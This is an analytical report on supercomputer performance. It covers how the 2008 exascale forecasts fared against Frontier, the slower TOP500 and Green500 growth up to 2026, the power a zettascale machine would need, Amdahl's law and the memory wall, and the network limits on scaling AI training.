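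Large nodes were possible because cooling had improved. The strawman's designers limited a processor chip to 150 watts, or about 215 with leakage, and a rack to 120 kilowatts, because they expected to cool the racks with air. Frontier's cabinets are water-cooled and can handle up to 400 kilowatts each. Kogge and Dally list 500-watt chips that can be cooled among the developments the group had not foreseen. Frontier's GPUs also have stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside them, which the group had broadly foreseen. According to Oak Ridge, this memory raised the speed of moving data about tenfold.

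Governments paid for some of the development. In 2010 DARPA started a program to develop a rack that could run HPL at more than a petaflop/s on 57 kilowatts, and gave contracts to Intel, NVIDIA, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Sandia National Laboratories, among others. A thousand such racks, enough for an exaflop/s, would still have needed 57 megawatts. The Department of Energy then spent more than $300 million over eight years on research at six companies to make chips more reliable and reach an exaflop/s on 20 megawatts.

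It is hard to be sure whether this funding succeeded. Oak Ridge calls Frontier proof that it did, but Oak Ridge is one of the department's own laboratories, and nobody can observe what the companies would have done without the money. Spread evenly, $300 million is about $6 million per company per year, which is small compared with a large chipmaker's research budget. GPU makers also had a growing market in machine learning, which gave them their own reasons to improve efficiency. The funding probably mattered more for things few other customers needed, such as networks and system software that keep a job running across thousands of nodes when some of them fail.

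### Faults

The group expected the strawman to break down every 39 minutes. It assumed that each processor, router and disk would fail about once in a million hours. With 223,872 processors, as many routers and 298,496 disks, the machine would have 0.75 failures an hour. Memory chips and power supplies raise the rate to 0.78, which the group doubled to 1.55 because experience suggested that only about half of all failures come from hardware. A version with four times as much memory would fail every 35 minutes. JASON also expected interruptions every few tens of minutes unless engineers made a special effort.

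Supercomputers cope with failures through checkpoints. The machine regularly saves the contents of its memory, and after a failure it goes back to the last saved state and repeats the lost work. If saving takes d seconds, the machine saves every t seconds, and failures are M seconds apart on average, then the share of time lost is roughly

d/t + t/(2M).

The first term is the time spent on saving. The second is the repeated work, since a failure destroys half an interval on average. The loss is smallest when t = √(2dM), and it is then √(2d/M). For failures 39 minutes apart, this gives:

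| Time to save | Best interval | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds (disks, with realistic delays) | 9 minutes | 23 percent |
| 6 seconds (disks at half their full speed) | 3 minutes | 7 percent |
| 0.7 seconds (flash memory in each node) | 1 minute | 2 percent |

The group's more careful calculation agrees with this to within a percentage point. With four times the memory and slow disks, the loss rises to 48 percent. The formula is valid only when d is much smaller than M. If saving takes as long as the average time between failures, the machine makes hardly any progress.

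Members of a follow-up study for DARPA reported that failures and recovery already wasted 20 percent or more of a large machine's capacity. Richards and Campbell's summary of the studies calls ordinary checkpoints "a non-starter" at exascale. Geist recalled a similar fear, based on 2009 error rates, that machines might fail faster than they could save their work.

Ordinary checkpoints remained in use. Frontier's nodes have their own non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, and this cut checkpoint times from minutes to seconds. Oak Ridge wrote in 2021, before Frontier's record run, that failures had become more frequent but that saving a checkpoint still took much less time than the average gap between them. Chips had also become more tolerant of errors. Kogge and Dally now say that reliability was "not a show-stopper". The original report already contained most of the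 solution, since its figures for flash memory showed a loss of only about 3 percent.

### A billion operations at once

Some members of the group worried more about parallelism than about power. Thomas Sterling, then at Louisiana State University, told Scientific Computing in 2011 that even unlimited power would not produce an exascale machine without enough parallel work to keep it busy. In 2009 most large programs did fewer than 10,000 things at once, and the record was about 100,000, according to Geist. The strawman had 664 million floating-point circuits to keep busy. It also needed spare work to do while some operations waited for data. Kogge (2009), in *Exascale Computing*, estimated that this would multiply the number of threads (separate streams of instructions) by 10 to 100.

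Frontier does need to perform nearly a billion operations at once, but programmers don't have to manage them one by one. They divide a problem among the nodes or the tens of thousands of GPUs, and each GPU spreads its share over thousands of circuits. Large nodes also help here, because a problem has to be divided among fewer of them. JASON's 2013 outline of an exascale machine still had a million nodes, about a hundred times as many as Frontier.

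The approach suits problems that divide into many similar pieces. The 2008 group had already named a few likely candidates, including a weather model and a program that simulates airflow around aircraft. It warned about programs with irregular data, such as searches through large networks, and Frontier's large nodes help those programs much less.

### How the forecast turned out

Members of the group and later advisers made several predictions that are specific enough to check.

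| Prediction | Made by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Current trends will not give an exaflop/s in 20 megawatts by 2015 | DARPA group, 2008 | Correct |
| Gradual progress will reach exascale around 2020 at best, with limited memory | Kogge, 2009 | 2022, with limited memory |
| Exascale machines are very likely by 2020, and GPU-like cores will do most of the work | Dally, 2011 | Right about the design, two years early |
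| A peak exaflop/s in 20 megawatts is likely in 6 to 10 years, but short of memory | JASON, 2013 | Correct, after 9 years |

Kogge and Dally compared the original report with Frontier in 2022. They calculate that computers reached an exaflop/s seven years after DARPA's goal and four years after the date projected from the 2008 speed trend. They credit the study with predicting flat clock speeds, large numbers of simple cores, stacked memory, nearly billion-way parallelism, and the dominance of data movement in energy use. Besides the points about cooling and reliability, they say it missed the combination of general processors with GPUs, the number of values a GPU handles with each instruction, and the rise of machine learning with its short number formats. Kogge led the study and Dally was largely responsible for the strawman, so they were assessing their own work, but they list its misses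 frankly.

The study's worst numerical error was its pessimism about ordinary commercial hardware. The group had fitted a line to the efficiency of past leading machines, which rose by 44 percent a year, and doubted that the trend could continue. Starting from Blue Gene/P's 0.35 gigaflops per watt in 2008, the line gives 4.5 in 2015 and 57 in 2022, close to Frontier's 52.2. The match is partly luck, because a different starting machine would give a different result. The heavyweight design started from a less efficient machine of 2006. By the group's own account, even its most optimistic version barely kept up with the trend, and more realistic estimates hardly rose at all. The optimistic figure for 2018 was about an eighth of what Summit achieved. The design assumed that standard processors would gain cores but otherwise change little, and it left out GPUs. The strawman did better because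 its designers added up the energy of each part and were free to change the design.

Only arithmetic speed improved by the factor of a thousand that DARPA had asked about. Frontier is more than a thousand times as fast as Roadrunner on HPL and more than a hundred times as efficient. But the leading machine's memory capacity per flop/s had fallen more than tenfold since 2008, so total capacity grew less than a hundredfold. The speed of memory and network connections also grew by much less than a thousandfold. Kogge and Dally conclude that Frontier met the exascale goals for programs that mostly do arithmetic, but not for programs limited by memory or communication.

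## Slower growth since exascale, and the power a zettascale machine would need

Frontier reached 1.102 exaflop/s on HPL in June 2022. Four years later LineShine took the record with 2.198 exaflop/s, almost twice as much. That is slow by the standards of the TOP500. In *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015) fitted a growth rate of 89 percent a year to the leading machines from 1993 to 2014, a doubling every 13 months. Extending this trend from Tianhe-2, which took the lead in 2013 with 33.9 petaflop/s, gives about 130 exaflop/s for June 2026.

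The margin between a new number one and the machine it replaces has also shrunk. *An Analysis of System Balance and Architectural Trends Based on Top500 Supercomputers* (Sim, Khan and Vazhkudai, 2020) found that from 1993 to 2018 each new number one had on average twice the score of its predecessor. El Capitan entered the list only 29 percent ahead of Frontier, and LineShine only 22 percent ahead of El Capitan.

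### The last place on the list

One large machine can move the record, so the speed of the 500th machine is a steadier measure. It grew by 90 percent a year from 1994 to 2008 and by 55 percent a year from then until 2015, according to TOP500. In November 2015 the last machine reached 204.3 teraflop/s. (Another TOP500 page has 206.3, which hardly changes the result.) In November 2026 it reached 2,857 teraflop/s. The average growth rate over those 11 years is

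(2,857 / 204.3)^(1/11) − 1 = 0.27,

or 27 percent a year. Most of the growth came in the first part of the period, since last place already took about 1,650 teraflop/s in June 2022.

| Period | Growth of the 500th machine per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–2008 | 90 percent | 1.1 years |
| 2008–2015 | 55 percent | 1.6 years |
| 2015–2022 | 37 percent | 2.2 years |
| 2022–2026 | 13 percent | 5.6 years |

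Strohmaier and colleagues pointed out that speeds had once grown a thousandfold in 11 years, but at the rate after 2008 would grow only a hundredfold in the same time. They expected growth to slow further if Moore's law faltered. Over the next 11 years, speeds grew 14-fold.

The November 2026 list has five exascale machines: LineShine, El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora and JUPITER Booster. Together they supply 7.4 of the list's 19.57 exaflop/s. The total rose by only 4.4 percent in six months. The list has 27 new machines, which TOP500 calls the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". The June list had 44, according to Tarre (2026), in *AMD chips power 191 supercomputers as rankings shift*. Until about 2012, an average of 190 machines were new on each list. Replacing the whole list would take 16 months at that rate and more than nine years at the latest one. Even the fastest newcomer, South Korea's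 HANGANG in 12th place, uses an NVIDIA chip that went into production in 2023.

### Slower chips or smaller purchases

The end of Dennard scaling doesn't fit the timing of the slowdown well. Strohmaier and colleagues looked at the new machines on each list that had no accelerators, and measured the number of processors separately from the speed of each one. Speed per processor grew by 45 percent a year both before and after 2008, because extra cores made up for flat clock speeds. The number of processors per machine grew by 29 percent a year before 2008 and by only 7 percent a year afterward. Multiplying the two growth factors gives both trends for the 500th machine, which are 1.87 a year before 2008 (1.45 × 1.29) and 1.55 a year afterward (1.45 × 1.07).

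So the first slowdown happened mainly because buyers stopped enlarging their machines. The end of Dennard scaling may still have contributed indirectly, because a larger machine costs more to run when chips' energy efficiency improves more slowly. The data cannot be used to separate the effect of electricity costs from that of purchase prices, and they exclude the GPU machines that were then taking over the top of the list.

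For the machines at the top, power measurements allow a different split, into efficiency and electricity:

| From | To | Speed | Efficiency | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2 (2013) | Frontier (2022) | 33 times | 27 times | 1.2 times |
| Frontier (2022) | El Capitan (2026) | 1.6 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Frontier (2022) | LineShine (2026) | 2.0 times | 1.0 times | 2.0 times |

Between Tianhe-2 and Frontier, efficiency doubled every 1.9 years, even though Dennard scaling had ended well before. Since 2022 the leading machines have become faster mostly by drawing more electricity, which accounts for all of LineShine's gain over Frontier.

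LineShine is unusual, however. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports that US export controls kept its designers from getting American GPUs. They instead built matrix-multiplication circuits into the cores of an ordinary processor. Each LX2 has 32 gigabytes of fast stacked memory and 256 gigabytes of slower memory, and the whole machine has about 13 petabytes, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* by the TOP500 editor Dongarra (2026). China has not disclosed the chip's manufacturer or manufacturing process. Matching Frontier's efficiency without GPUs is impressive, but LineShine's score is a poor guide to what the best available chips could do. El Capitan is a better guide, and its 17 percent gain in efficiency over Frontier's first result is also small.

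### Budgets

The US government paid about $600 million for Frontier and about the same for El Capitan, which entered the list two and a half years later at 1.742 exaflop/s. El Capitan was 58 percent faster, so the speed available for that sum grew at a rate that would double it every 3.8 years. The top speed on the list has grown at roughly the same rate since 2022. This rough calculation from two contracts suggests that flat budgets and slower progress in chips are together enough to explain the pace.

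Public spending has not been entirely flat. AMD has a $1 billion deal with the Department of Energy for two machines, and the first, Lux, entered the TOP500 list in 14th place in November (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). But public computing centers buy new machines slowly. Lockwood (2025) writes in *SC'25 recap* that they used to get one about every five years "without a strong reason to change much". Lockwood thinks AI has now become that reason, and that centers have to adopt an AI mission to survive.

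### Machines that never ran the test

According to 翁, the TOP500's organizers think growth has moved to "AI factories". *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) also links the record low number of new systems to AI data centers that absorb the hardware. The owners of these data centers rarely have a reason to run HPL, because it takes the machine away from paying work for hours and measures 64-bit arithmetic that their customers don't use.

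If the speed of the 500th machine had kept growing by 55 percent a year after 2015, a machine would now need about 25 petaflop/s to make the list. Fewer than 90 machines on the June list were that fast. Capella, a university machine in Dresden with H100 GPUs, ranked 88th with 24 petaflop/s and drew 445 kilowatts. Adding a little over 400 unlisted machines of about Capella's size would therefore be enough to put the entry threshold back on its old trend. AI companies own far more hardware than that. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips installed worldwide are equivalent to more than 15 million H100s.

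The slow growth at the bottom of the list since 2022 may therefore reflect who submits results more than how much computing power has been built. Some AI machines are on the list, though. The Next Platform (2025) counted 21 new entries in November 2025 that combined Intel processors with recent NVIDIA GPUs, and these supplied 47 percent of the speed added to that list. But unlisted AI clusters can't account for the slowdown of 2008, when hardly any existed, and they explain less every year as AI chips lose double-precision speed. At theoretical peak, 360 H100s could match Capella's score, but it would take more than 18,000 of the newer B300s.

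The slowdown at the top may be worse than the TOP500 list suggests, because some large Chinese machines are missing from it. China had 109 systems on the list in November 2015 and 18 in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Two large machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, have never been listed, though Tom's Hardware reports that experts have long believed China had exascale hardware before LineShine. If an unlisted machine reached exascale around 2021, the doubling to LineShine took five years instead of four.

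### Four flat years on the Green500

The Green500 shows the same stall in efficiency, and there neither the size of a machine nor its owner's budget matters much. Four machines have held first place since Frontier's debut:

| First place from | Machine | Gigaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Frontier's test system, United States | 62.7 |
| November 2022 | Henri, United States | 65.1 |
| June 2024 | JEDI, Germany | 72.7 |
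| November 2025 | KAIROS, France | 73.3 |

KAIROS still led in June 2026, so the best efficiency had risen by 17 percent in four years. At that rate it would take about 18 years to double, whereas it doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023.

KAIROS is also tiny, at 3 petaflop/s. JUPITER Booster uses the same type of chip and the same cabinet design, but it is about 330 times as fast and reaches only 63 gigaflops per watt. A large machine loses some efficiency to its network and to processors waiting for one another, so a Green500 record is an optimistic basis for estimating the efficiency of a much larger system.

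The top ten systems on the June Green500 all use either NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, which date from 2022, or AMD's MI300A, from 2023. Newer chips would normally have displaced them, but NVIDIA has cut double-precision hardware since Hopper. For this reason, The Register's *Nvidia's green500 dominance continues as France's Kairos super takes efficiency title* (2025) doubts that the company can keep its position. At its double-precision peak and full 700 watts, Hopper's H100 chip alone reaches 96 gigaflops per watt. The double-precision circuits in NVIDIA's newer Rubin chip would reach only 14 at the chip's full power. Emulation would raise that to 87, which is still below the H100, and the rules of HPL don't allow it.

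The four flat years therefore don't show that 64-bit arithmetic has reached a physical limit. A company could surely beat KAIROS by designing an accelerator for scientists and making it with the newest manufacturing process. But it would have to recover the development cost from a much smaller market, and that obstacle may last longer than a technical one.

### From 60 gigaflops per watt to 2,000

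Scientists could use much faster computers. LineShine can simulate the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice of the whole Earth on a one-kilometer grid, but it simulates only about one year per day, according to Dongarra. At that rate, a century would take more than three months.

The best-known estimate of the power a zettascale machine would need came from AMD. In a conference talk in 2023, its chief executive, Lisa Su, extended the trend in supercomputer efficiency, which had been doubling every 2.2 years. Around 2035 this would give 2,140 gigaflops per watt, and a zettaflop/s would take

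10^21 / (2.14 × 10^12) = 4.7 × 10^8 watts,

or roughly 500 megawatts. Su compared this to half the output of a nuclear power plant and presented it as a reason to improve efficiency faster than the trend.

Supercomputers' energy efficiency fell far short of the trend the first time it was tested. Extending the trend from Frontier's 52.2 gigaflops per watt in June 2022 gives 184 for June 2026, but no machine on that month's list came close.

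| Efficiency | Gigaflops per watt | Power for one zettaflop/s |
|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 52.07 | 19.2 gigawatts |
| El Capitan | 60.94 | 16.4 gigawatts |
| KAIROS | 73.28 | 13.6 gigawatts |
| AMD's trend for mid-2026 | 184 | 5.4 gigawatts |
| AMD's projection for about 2035 | 2,140 | 0.47 gigawatts |

Oak Ridge's rule of thumb is that a megawatt of power costs a million dollars a year. At that rate, electricity for a zettascale version of El Capitan would cost about $16 billion a year, more than 25 times the purchase price of El Capitan itself.

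The length of the wait depends almost entirely on how fast efficiency improves. The next table starts from El Capitan's efficiency in mid-2026.

| Efficiency doubles every | Basis | Power for a zettaflop/s in mid-2035 | Falls to 500 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 years | AMD's trend | 1 gigawatt | 2037 |
| 3 years | Summit (2018) to El Capitan (2024) | 2 gigawatts | 2041 |
| 18 years | Green500 leaders, 2022–2026 | 12 gigawatts | after 2100 |

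Few people would defend the last row as a forecast, since one good chip for scientific computing would break the trend. But even if growth returned to AMD's old rate now, the slowdown has already delayed a zettascale machine by two or three years.

### Whether the trend can resume

Kogge and Dally are more pessimistic than AMD. They estimate that the arithmetic alone in a zettascale machine would take 2 to 3 gigawatts, or 2 to 3 picojoules per operation, before any power for memory, network or control. This estimate already assumes that circuits improve, since their figure of 10 picojoules for a 64-bit unit of 2022 comes to about 5 per operation if the unit does a multiplication and an addition together.

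The two estimates can't both be right. AMD's 2,140 gigaflops per watt allows 0.47 picojoules per operation for the entire machine, about a fifth of what Kogge and Dally expect arithmetic alone to use. The estimates differ because AMD extrapolated from the trend in past machines, while Kogge and Dally considered the circuits.

There is some historical support for the trend line, since the trend that DARPA's experts doubted in 2008 led almost exactly to Frontier. But designs of that period used most of their power for things other than arithmetic, so engineers had more waste to remove. El Capitan uses 16.4 picojoules per operation in total. If about 5 of these go into arithmetic, eliminating all other energy use would make the machine only about three times as efficient, while AMD's projection requires a factor of 35. The remaining factor of more than ten would have to come from the arithmetic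 circuits, and the energy of arithmetic fell only by a factor of 2 to 4 between the 45 nm and 7 nm generations, which were about a decade apart.

For double precision on conventional chips, Kogge and Dally's figure looks more accurate, and a zettascale machine in the mid-2030s would probably need several gigawatts. AMD's number could still prove right for a mixture of work. Su's proposals included AI models that replace part of a simulation and run in low precision. A machine that did most of its operations this way could be as useful to some users as one that runs at a zettaflop/s, without reaching that speed on HPL.

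### Intel's target of 2027

In October 2021 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, set a much earlier goal of 2027 for zettascale. Raja Koduri, who led Intel's graphics business, later split the required speedup into factors of 16 from chip architecture, 5 from manufacturing, 3 from moving data more efficiently, and 2 from power and cooling. Together these make 480, which would raise the 2 exaflop/s peak planned for Aurora to just under a zettaflop/s.

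The plan depended on all four factors, and each was large for six years. Aurora arrived late, passing an exaflop/s on HPL only in 2024, and it has the lowest efficiency of the five exascale machines. In 2023 Intel canceled the GPU that was to follow Aurora's. Its replacement, Falcon Shores, was meant to combine processor and GPU in one package. Intel dropped that idea the same year, and in January 2025, after Koduri and Gelsinger had both left, it announced that it would use the chip only for internal tests. Aurora is still the only machine in the top ten with Intel accelerators.

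### The machines on order

The successors governments have announced are much closer to today's machines than to a zettaflop/s. Oak Ridge expects Discovery, the second machine in AMD's deal with the Department of Energy, in 2028. The laboratory hopes it will have three to five times Frontier's throughput on scientific programs. AMD and the French manufacturer Eviden won the contract for Alice Recoque, a planned exascale machine in France, according to climateerinvest's *Top500 Supercomputers List, November 2025* (2025).

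Japan plans to start FugakuNEXT around 2030, with processors from Fujitsu and GPUs from NVIDIA. In 2025 its developers gave a target of more than 600 exaflop/s within about 40 megawatts, but using 8-bit numbers and a method that skips some zeros. That would be 15,000 gigaflops per watt, about 250 times El Capitan's double-precision efficiency.

Announcements that quote "AI performance" instead of double-precision speed have begun to blur the meaning of "zettascale". In October 2025 NVIDIA and the Department of Energy announced two machines for Argonne National Laboratory, Solstice and Equinox, with a combined 110,000 Blackwell GPUs and 2,200 exaflop/s (2.2 zettaflop/s) of "AI performance". In double precision, the same number of GPUs would have a theoretical peak of about 4 exaflop/s if they were all B200s, or 0.14 exaflop/s if they were all B300s.

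## Memory, communication and the limits of adding processors

Several gigawatts of electricity would not be enough to make a zettascale machine useful, because processors working on the same problem spend part of their time waiting for memory or for one another. On some problems, they spend almost all of their time waiting.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

In the 1960s some computer designers expected future gains to come from connecting many processors. Gene Amdahl of IBM argued against them in 1967 in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*. He observed that about 40 percent of the instructions computers executed were "housekeeping", such as managing data, and that this work seemed to be sequential. Programmers might halve that share but probably could not cut it to a third of its size. However many processors were added, the computer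 would then run at most five to seven times as fast.

The paper has no formula, but one follows from the argument. Let s be the share of a program's running time, on one processor, that goes into steps which must happen one after another. Extra processors shorten only the rest. A program that takes one unit of time on one processor takes s + (1 − s)/N on N processors, so

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

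This is Amdahl's law. However large N becomes, the speedup stays below 1/s.

If a job would take one processor a million hours, or 114 years, and one of those hours is serial work that can't be divided among processors, a million processors would finish it in about two hours, one for the serial work and one for the rest. All but one of the processors would be idle during the serial hour, so about half the machine's capacity would be lost.

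| Processors | Speedup with a serial share of one in a million | Capacity in use |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90,909 | 91 percent |
| 1 million | 500,000 | 50 percent |
| 10 million | 909,091 | 9 percent |
| 100 million | 990,099 | 1 percent |

Two decades later, three programs at Sandia National Laboratories ran 1,016 to 1,021 times as fast on 1,024 processors as on one. Their serial shares were 0.4 to 0.8 percent, for which Amdahl's formula gives speedups of only about 110 to 200. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, explained that people with a larger machine rarely run the same problem on it. They choose a finer grid or add more detail, and keep the running time about the same. The parallel work grows with the machine, while loading the program and other serial steps take as long as before. If these steps take a share s′ of the time on the parallel machine, a single processor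 would need s′ + (1 − s′)N units of time for the same job, so

scaled speedup = N − (N − 1)s′.

With s′ at 0.4 percent and 1,024 processors, the formula gives a speedup of 1,020. In the million-hour example, a job with ten times as much parallel work takes 11 hours instead of two, but it now uses 91 percent of the machine's capacity.

Gustafson's formula agrees with Amdahl's law, although *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) reports that newspaper stories about the Sandia result suggested the law had been disproved. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that Gustafson defined the serial share by the time on the parallel machine, whereas Amdahl's formula needs the share on a single processor. A serial share of 0.4 percent on 1,024 processors is only about four millionths on one, and Amdahl's formula then also gives a speedup of 1,020.

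Gustafson's reply applies to solving bigger problems, not to solving the same problem faster. In many simulations, the serial part also grows with the problem. Amdahl had noted that the time step of a physical simulation depends on its grid spacing, because effects must not jump past neighboring points. Halving the spacing in three dimensions gives eight times as many points, but typically also twice as many time steps, and each step needs the result of the one before. Even with eight times as many processors, the simulation then takes twice as long. This added time matters for climate models, since LineShine already needs a day to simulate one year on a one-kilometer grid.

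### The memory wall

Larger problems also need more memory, which has not kept up with arithmetic. Memory capacity per flop/s has fallen more than tenfold since 2008, and Kogge and Dally found that in the leading machines memory bandwidth (the bytes that memory delivers per second) had also fallen more than threefold relative to flop/s. Engineers call the growing gap between the speeds of arithmetic and memory the memory wall.

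Whether a program hits this wall depends on how often it reuses each number it loads from memory. NVIDIA's H100 can do about 10^15 multiplications and additions of 8-bit (one-byte) numbers per second, but its memory delivers only 3.35 terabytes per second. To run at full speed, the chip must do about 299 multiplications for every byte it moves. Multiplying two square tables with n rows takes n³ multiplications and moves 3n² numbers, or n/3 multiplications per number. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that the H100 therefore needs tables with about 900 rows or more. Multiplying a large table by a single column of numbers uses each entry only once, which limits the chip to about 0.3 percent of its peak speed.

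HPL reuses numbers heavily because it works on large tables. HPCG, the companion test, also solves a system of linear equations, but a sparse one, in which almost all coefficients are zero. Each unknown stands for a point in a three-dimensional grid and affects only the equations for that point and its 26 nearest neighbors. The program repeatedly improves a rough solution, and each time it has to read all the coefficients and add up numbers from the whole machine. A coefficient takes 8 bytes, plus typically 4 to record its position, and the program uses it for one multiplication and one addition, which makes 6 bytes per operation. Kogge and Dally put the total at 8 to 10 bytes. At 8 bytes per operation, an H100 could reach 0.42 teraflop/s, or 0.6 percent of its double-precision peak.

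Scores in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) are about that low:

| Machine | HPL, petaflop/s | HPCG, petaflop/s | HPCG as a share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.00 | 1.0 percent |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.41 | 1.0 percent |
| Fugaku | 442 | 16.00 | 3.6 percent |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 14.05 | 1.0 percent |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 5.61 | 0.6 percent |
| CHIE-4 | 135 | 3.76 | 2.8 percent |

On HPL, LineShine is five times as fast as Fugaku, a Japanese machine from 2020, but on HPCG it is only 1.4 times as fast. Most scientific programs fall between the two tests, so they may speed up far less than an HPL record suggests.

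The memory wall lowers the share of each processor's peak speed that applications can use, but machines can still grow because each new processor usually brings its own memory and bandwidth. A share of only one percent is partly a design choice, since Fugaku scored higher by providing more bandwidth for each unit of arithmetic. Kogge and Dally want memory that can deliver single numbers instead of whole blocks, and networks that handle small messages better. They think specialized hardware of this kind, with help from AI, might make real applications a thousand times as fast.

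### Végh's performance wall

János Végh, a Hungarian computer scientist, argued in *How Amdahl's law restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* (2017) that Amdahl's law caps the performance of machines built from ordinary sequential processors. One example he cited was Gyoukou, a Japanese machine that took fourth place on the TOP500 with only 12 percent of its processors in use. He believed that using the rest could not have raised its score.

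Végh treats every delay as serial work. One core has to start the job, hand out the data and collect the results. A signal takes about a microsecond to travel through 100 meters of cable and back, which is a thousand ticks of a 1-gigahertz clock. The operating system may add 20,000 ticks. The first core also has to address the others one at a time, so the delay grows with the size of the machine. Végh calculated each machine's effective serial share from its HPL speed and theoretical peak, then extrapolated to larger machines with the same share.

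*The performance wall of parallelized sequential computing* (Végh, 2019) turned this into numerical forecasts. After Frontier's debut, a revision of *Finally, how many efficiencies the supercomputers have?* (Végh, 2020) added limits on the number of cores.

| Forecast | Best result by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| HPL speed levels off near 0.35 exaflop/s (2019) | 2.198 exaflop/s |
| HPL speed stays below 10 exaflop/s even on very optimistic assumptions (2019) | 2.198 exaflop/s |
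| Work like HPCG stays below 10 petaflop/s on the same assumptions (2019) | 22.00 petaflop/s |
| About 10 million cores at most can cooperate on HPL (revision) | 13.8 million cores at 80 percent of peak |

Only the 10-exaflop/s limit has not been exceeded, and no machine has yet come close enough to test it. Végh called Frontier's result a "theoretically unpredictable" jump and attributed it to the close integration of the machine's processors and GPUs. That explanation cannot apply to LineShine, which has no GPUs.

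The revised paper also gives a limit of about a million cores for HPCG. Végh objects that machines often run this test on a fraction of their cores, and that the TOP500 no longer publishes how many. Memory bandwidth provides an independent check on how many LineShine used. At 8 bytes per operation, its 22 petaflop/s requires 176 petabytes per second. A million cores is about 3,300 processors, and each would have to read 53 terabytes per second, more than ten times the speed measured on NVIDIA's H200. If all 45,360 processors shared the load, each would read a plausible 3.9 terabytes per second, so LineShine almost certainly used far more than a million cores.

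Végh's main mistake was to hold the serial share constant. On HPL, the arithmetic grows with the cube of the number of equations, but the amount of data to distribute grows only with the square, so larger problems have a smaller serial share. Gustafson made this argument, which Végh rejects as a misreading of Amdahl. One core also doesn't have to contact all the others directly. If every processor that has received a message passes it on to another in each round, 16 rounds reach 65,536 processors.

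Végh's formula gives Summit an effective serial share of 1.7 × 10^−7. TOP500 lists a theoretical peak of 2.736 exaflop/s for LineShine, which makes its share about 1.8 × 10^−8, about a tenth of Summit's. Extrapolating from LineShine would put the ceiling near 11 exaflop/s, about 30 times as high as the 2019 forecast. The speed-of-light part of the argument is sound, but by Végh's own estimate it would allow 1,000 exaflop/s.

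### Steps and batches in AI training

Training a neural network is also a chain of steps. In each step, the program runs a batch of tokens through the model and works out how to change every parameter (an adjustable number in the model) to reduce the error. This set of changes is called the gradient. The program applies the gradient before starting the next batch, so each step must wait for the previous one to end.

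Developers divide each training step among GPUs in several ways. In data parallelism, each group of GPUs gets a full copy of the model and a share of the batch. Developers can also split the tables of numbers within a layer across GPUs, or place different layers or different "experts" (parts of the model that each process only some of the tokens) on different GPUs. All of these methods create network traffic. With data parallelism, for instance, the GPUs must add up the gradients from all the copies at every step, and each copy receives about two numbers per parameter.

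As the number of GPUs grows, each one gets a smaller piece of the work. Multiplying two d-by-d matrices takes d³ multiplications, while the amount of data the GPUs exchange grows with d². Halving d therefore leaves an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the traffic. If the developer keeps dividing the work, the GPUs end up waiting for the network.

Larger batches would give each GPU more to do, but they have diminishing returns. A gradient from a few tokens is a noisy guide to the best change, and more tokens reduce the noise. Beyond some point the guide is already good, and extra tokens add little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use the approximation

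progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + B/b),

where b is the batch size and B a constant for the model at that stage of training. If b equals B, a step makes half the maximum progress. Doubling the batch raises this to two thirds, so twice the computation buys only a third more progress. B grows as the model improves, and the study assumes that the usable batch grows with the sixth root of total training computation. A run a million times as large could then use batches only ten times as large.

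With these assumptions, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs and searched for the best way to divide each one. They recorded the size at which the GPUs fell below 80 percent of the speed that one GPU can sustain alone. The figures are for dense models, which have no separate experts:

| Assumption | Size of run, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| H100 GPUs with the network of 2024 | 2 × 10^28 |
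| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 |
| NVIDIA's fastest links between all GPUs, not just groups of eight | 4 × 10^29 |
| Shorter delays and faster links together | 5 × 10^31 |
| 2024 hardware, but batches grow with the cube root of computation | 3 × 10^33 |

Faster chips do not necessarily raise the limit. The older A100 had a slightly higher limit than the H100, at 3 × 10^28 FLOP, because arithmetic speed roughly tripled between the two chips while network bandwidth only doubled.

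Past this point, adding GPUs helps less. While bandwidth is the bottleneck, ten times as many GPUs give roughly five times the speed. Latency, the delay before even the smallest result arrives, sets a harder limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication, including communication. A model with 100 layers needs at least 400 of these in sequence per training step, or 3.6 milliseconds, which limits a three-month run to about 2.2 billion steps. With batches of 4 million tokens, the model can train on 8.8 × 10^15 tokens, enough for 4.4 × 10^14 parameters at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the largest run that any number of GPUs could complete in three months is therefore about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

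The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. If that trend has continued since Grok 4 appeared in July 2025, the largest runs now use around 5 × 10^27 FLOP. At that rate, they would pass 2 × 10^28 FLOP in late 2027 and reach the latency limit around 2032.

These dates are rough. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their closed-form estimates could be off by a factor of 10 or 100, and developers seldom disclose their batch sizes. NVIDIA now sells racks in which 72 GPUs share its fastest links, which should raise the lower limit. Longer runs would also raise the latency limit, which grows with the square of the training time. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer training, though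 developers cannot extend runs forever without falling behind competitors. Developers may well run out of money before they reach the network's limits. At the rental prices of September 2024, a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

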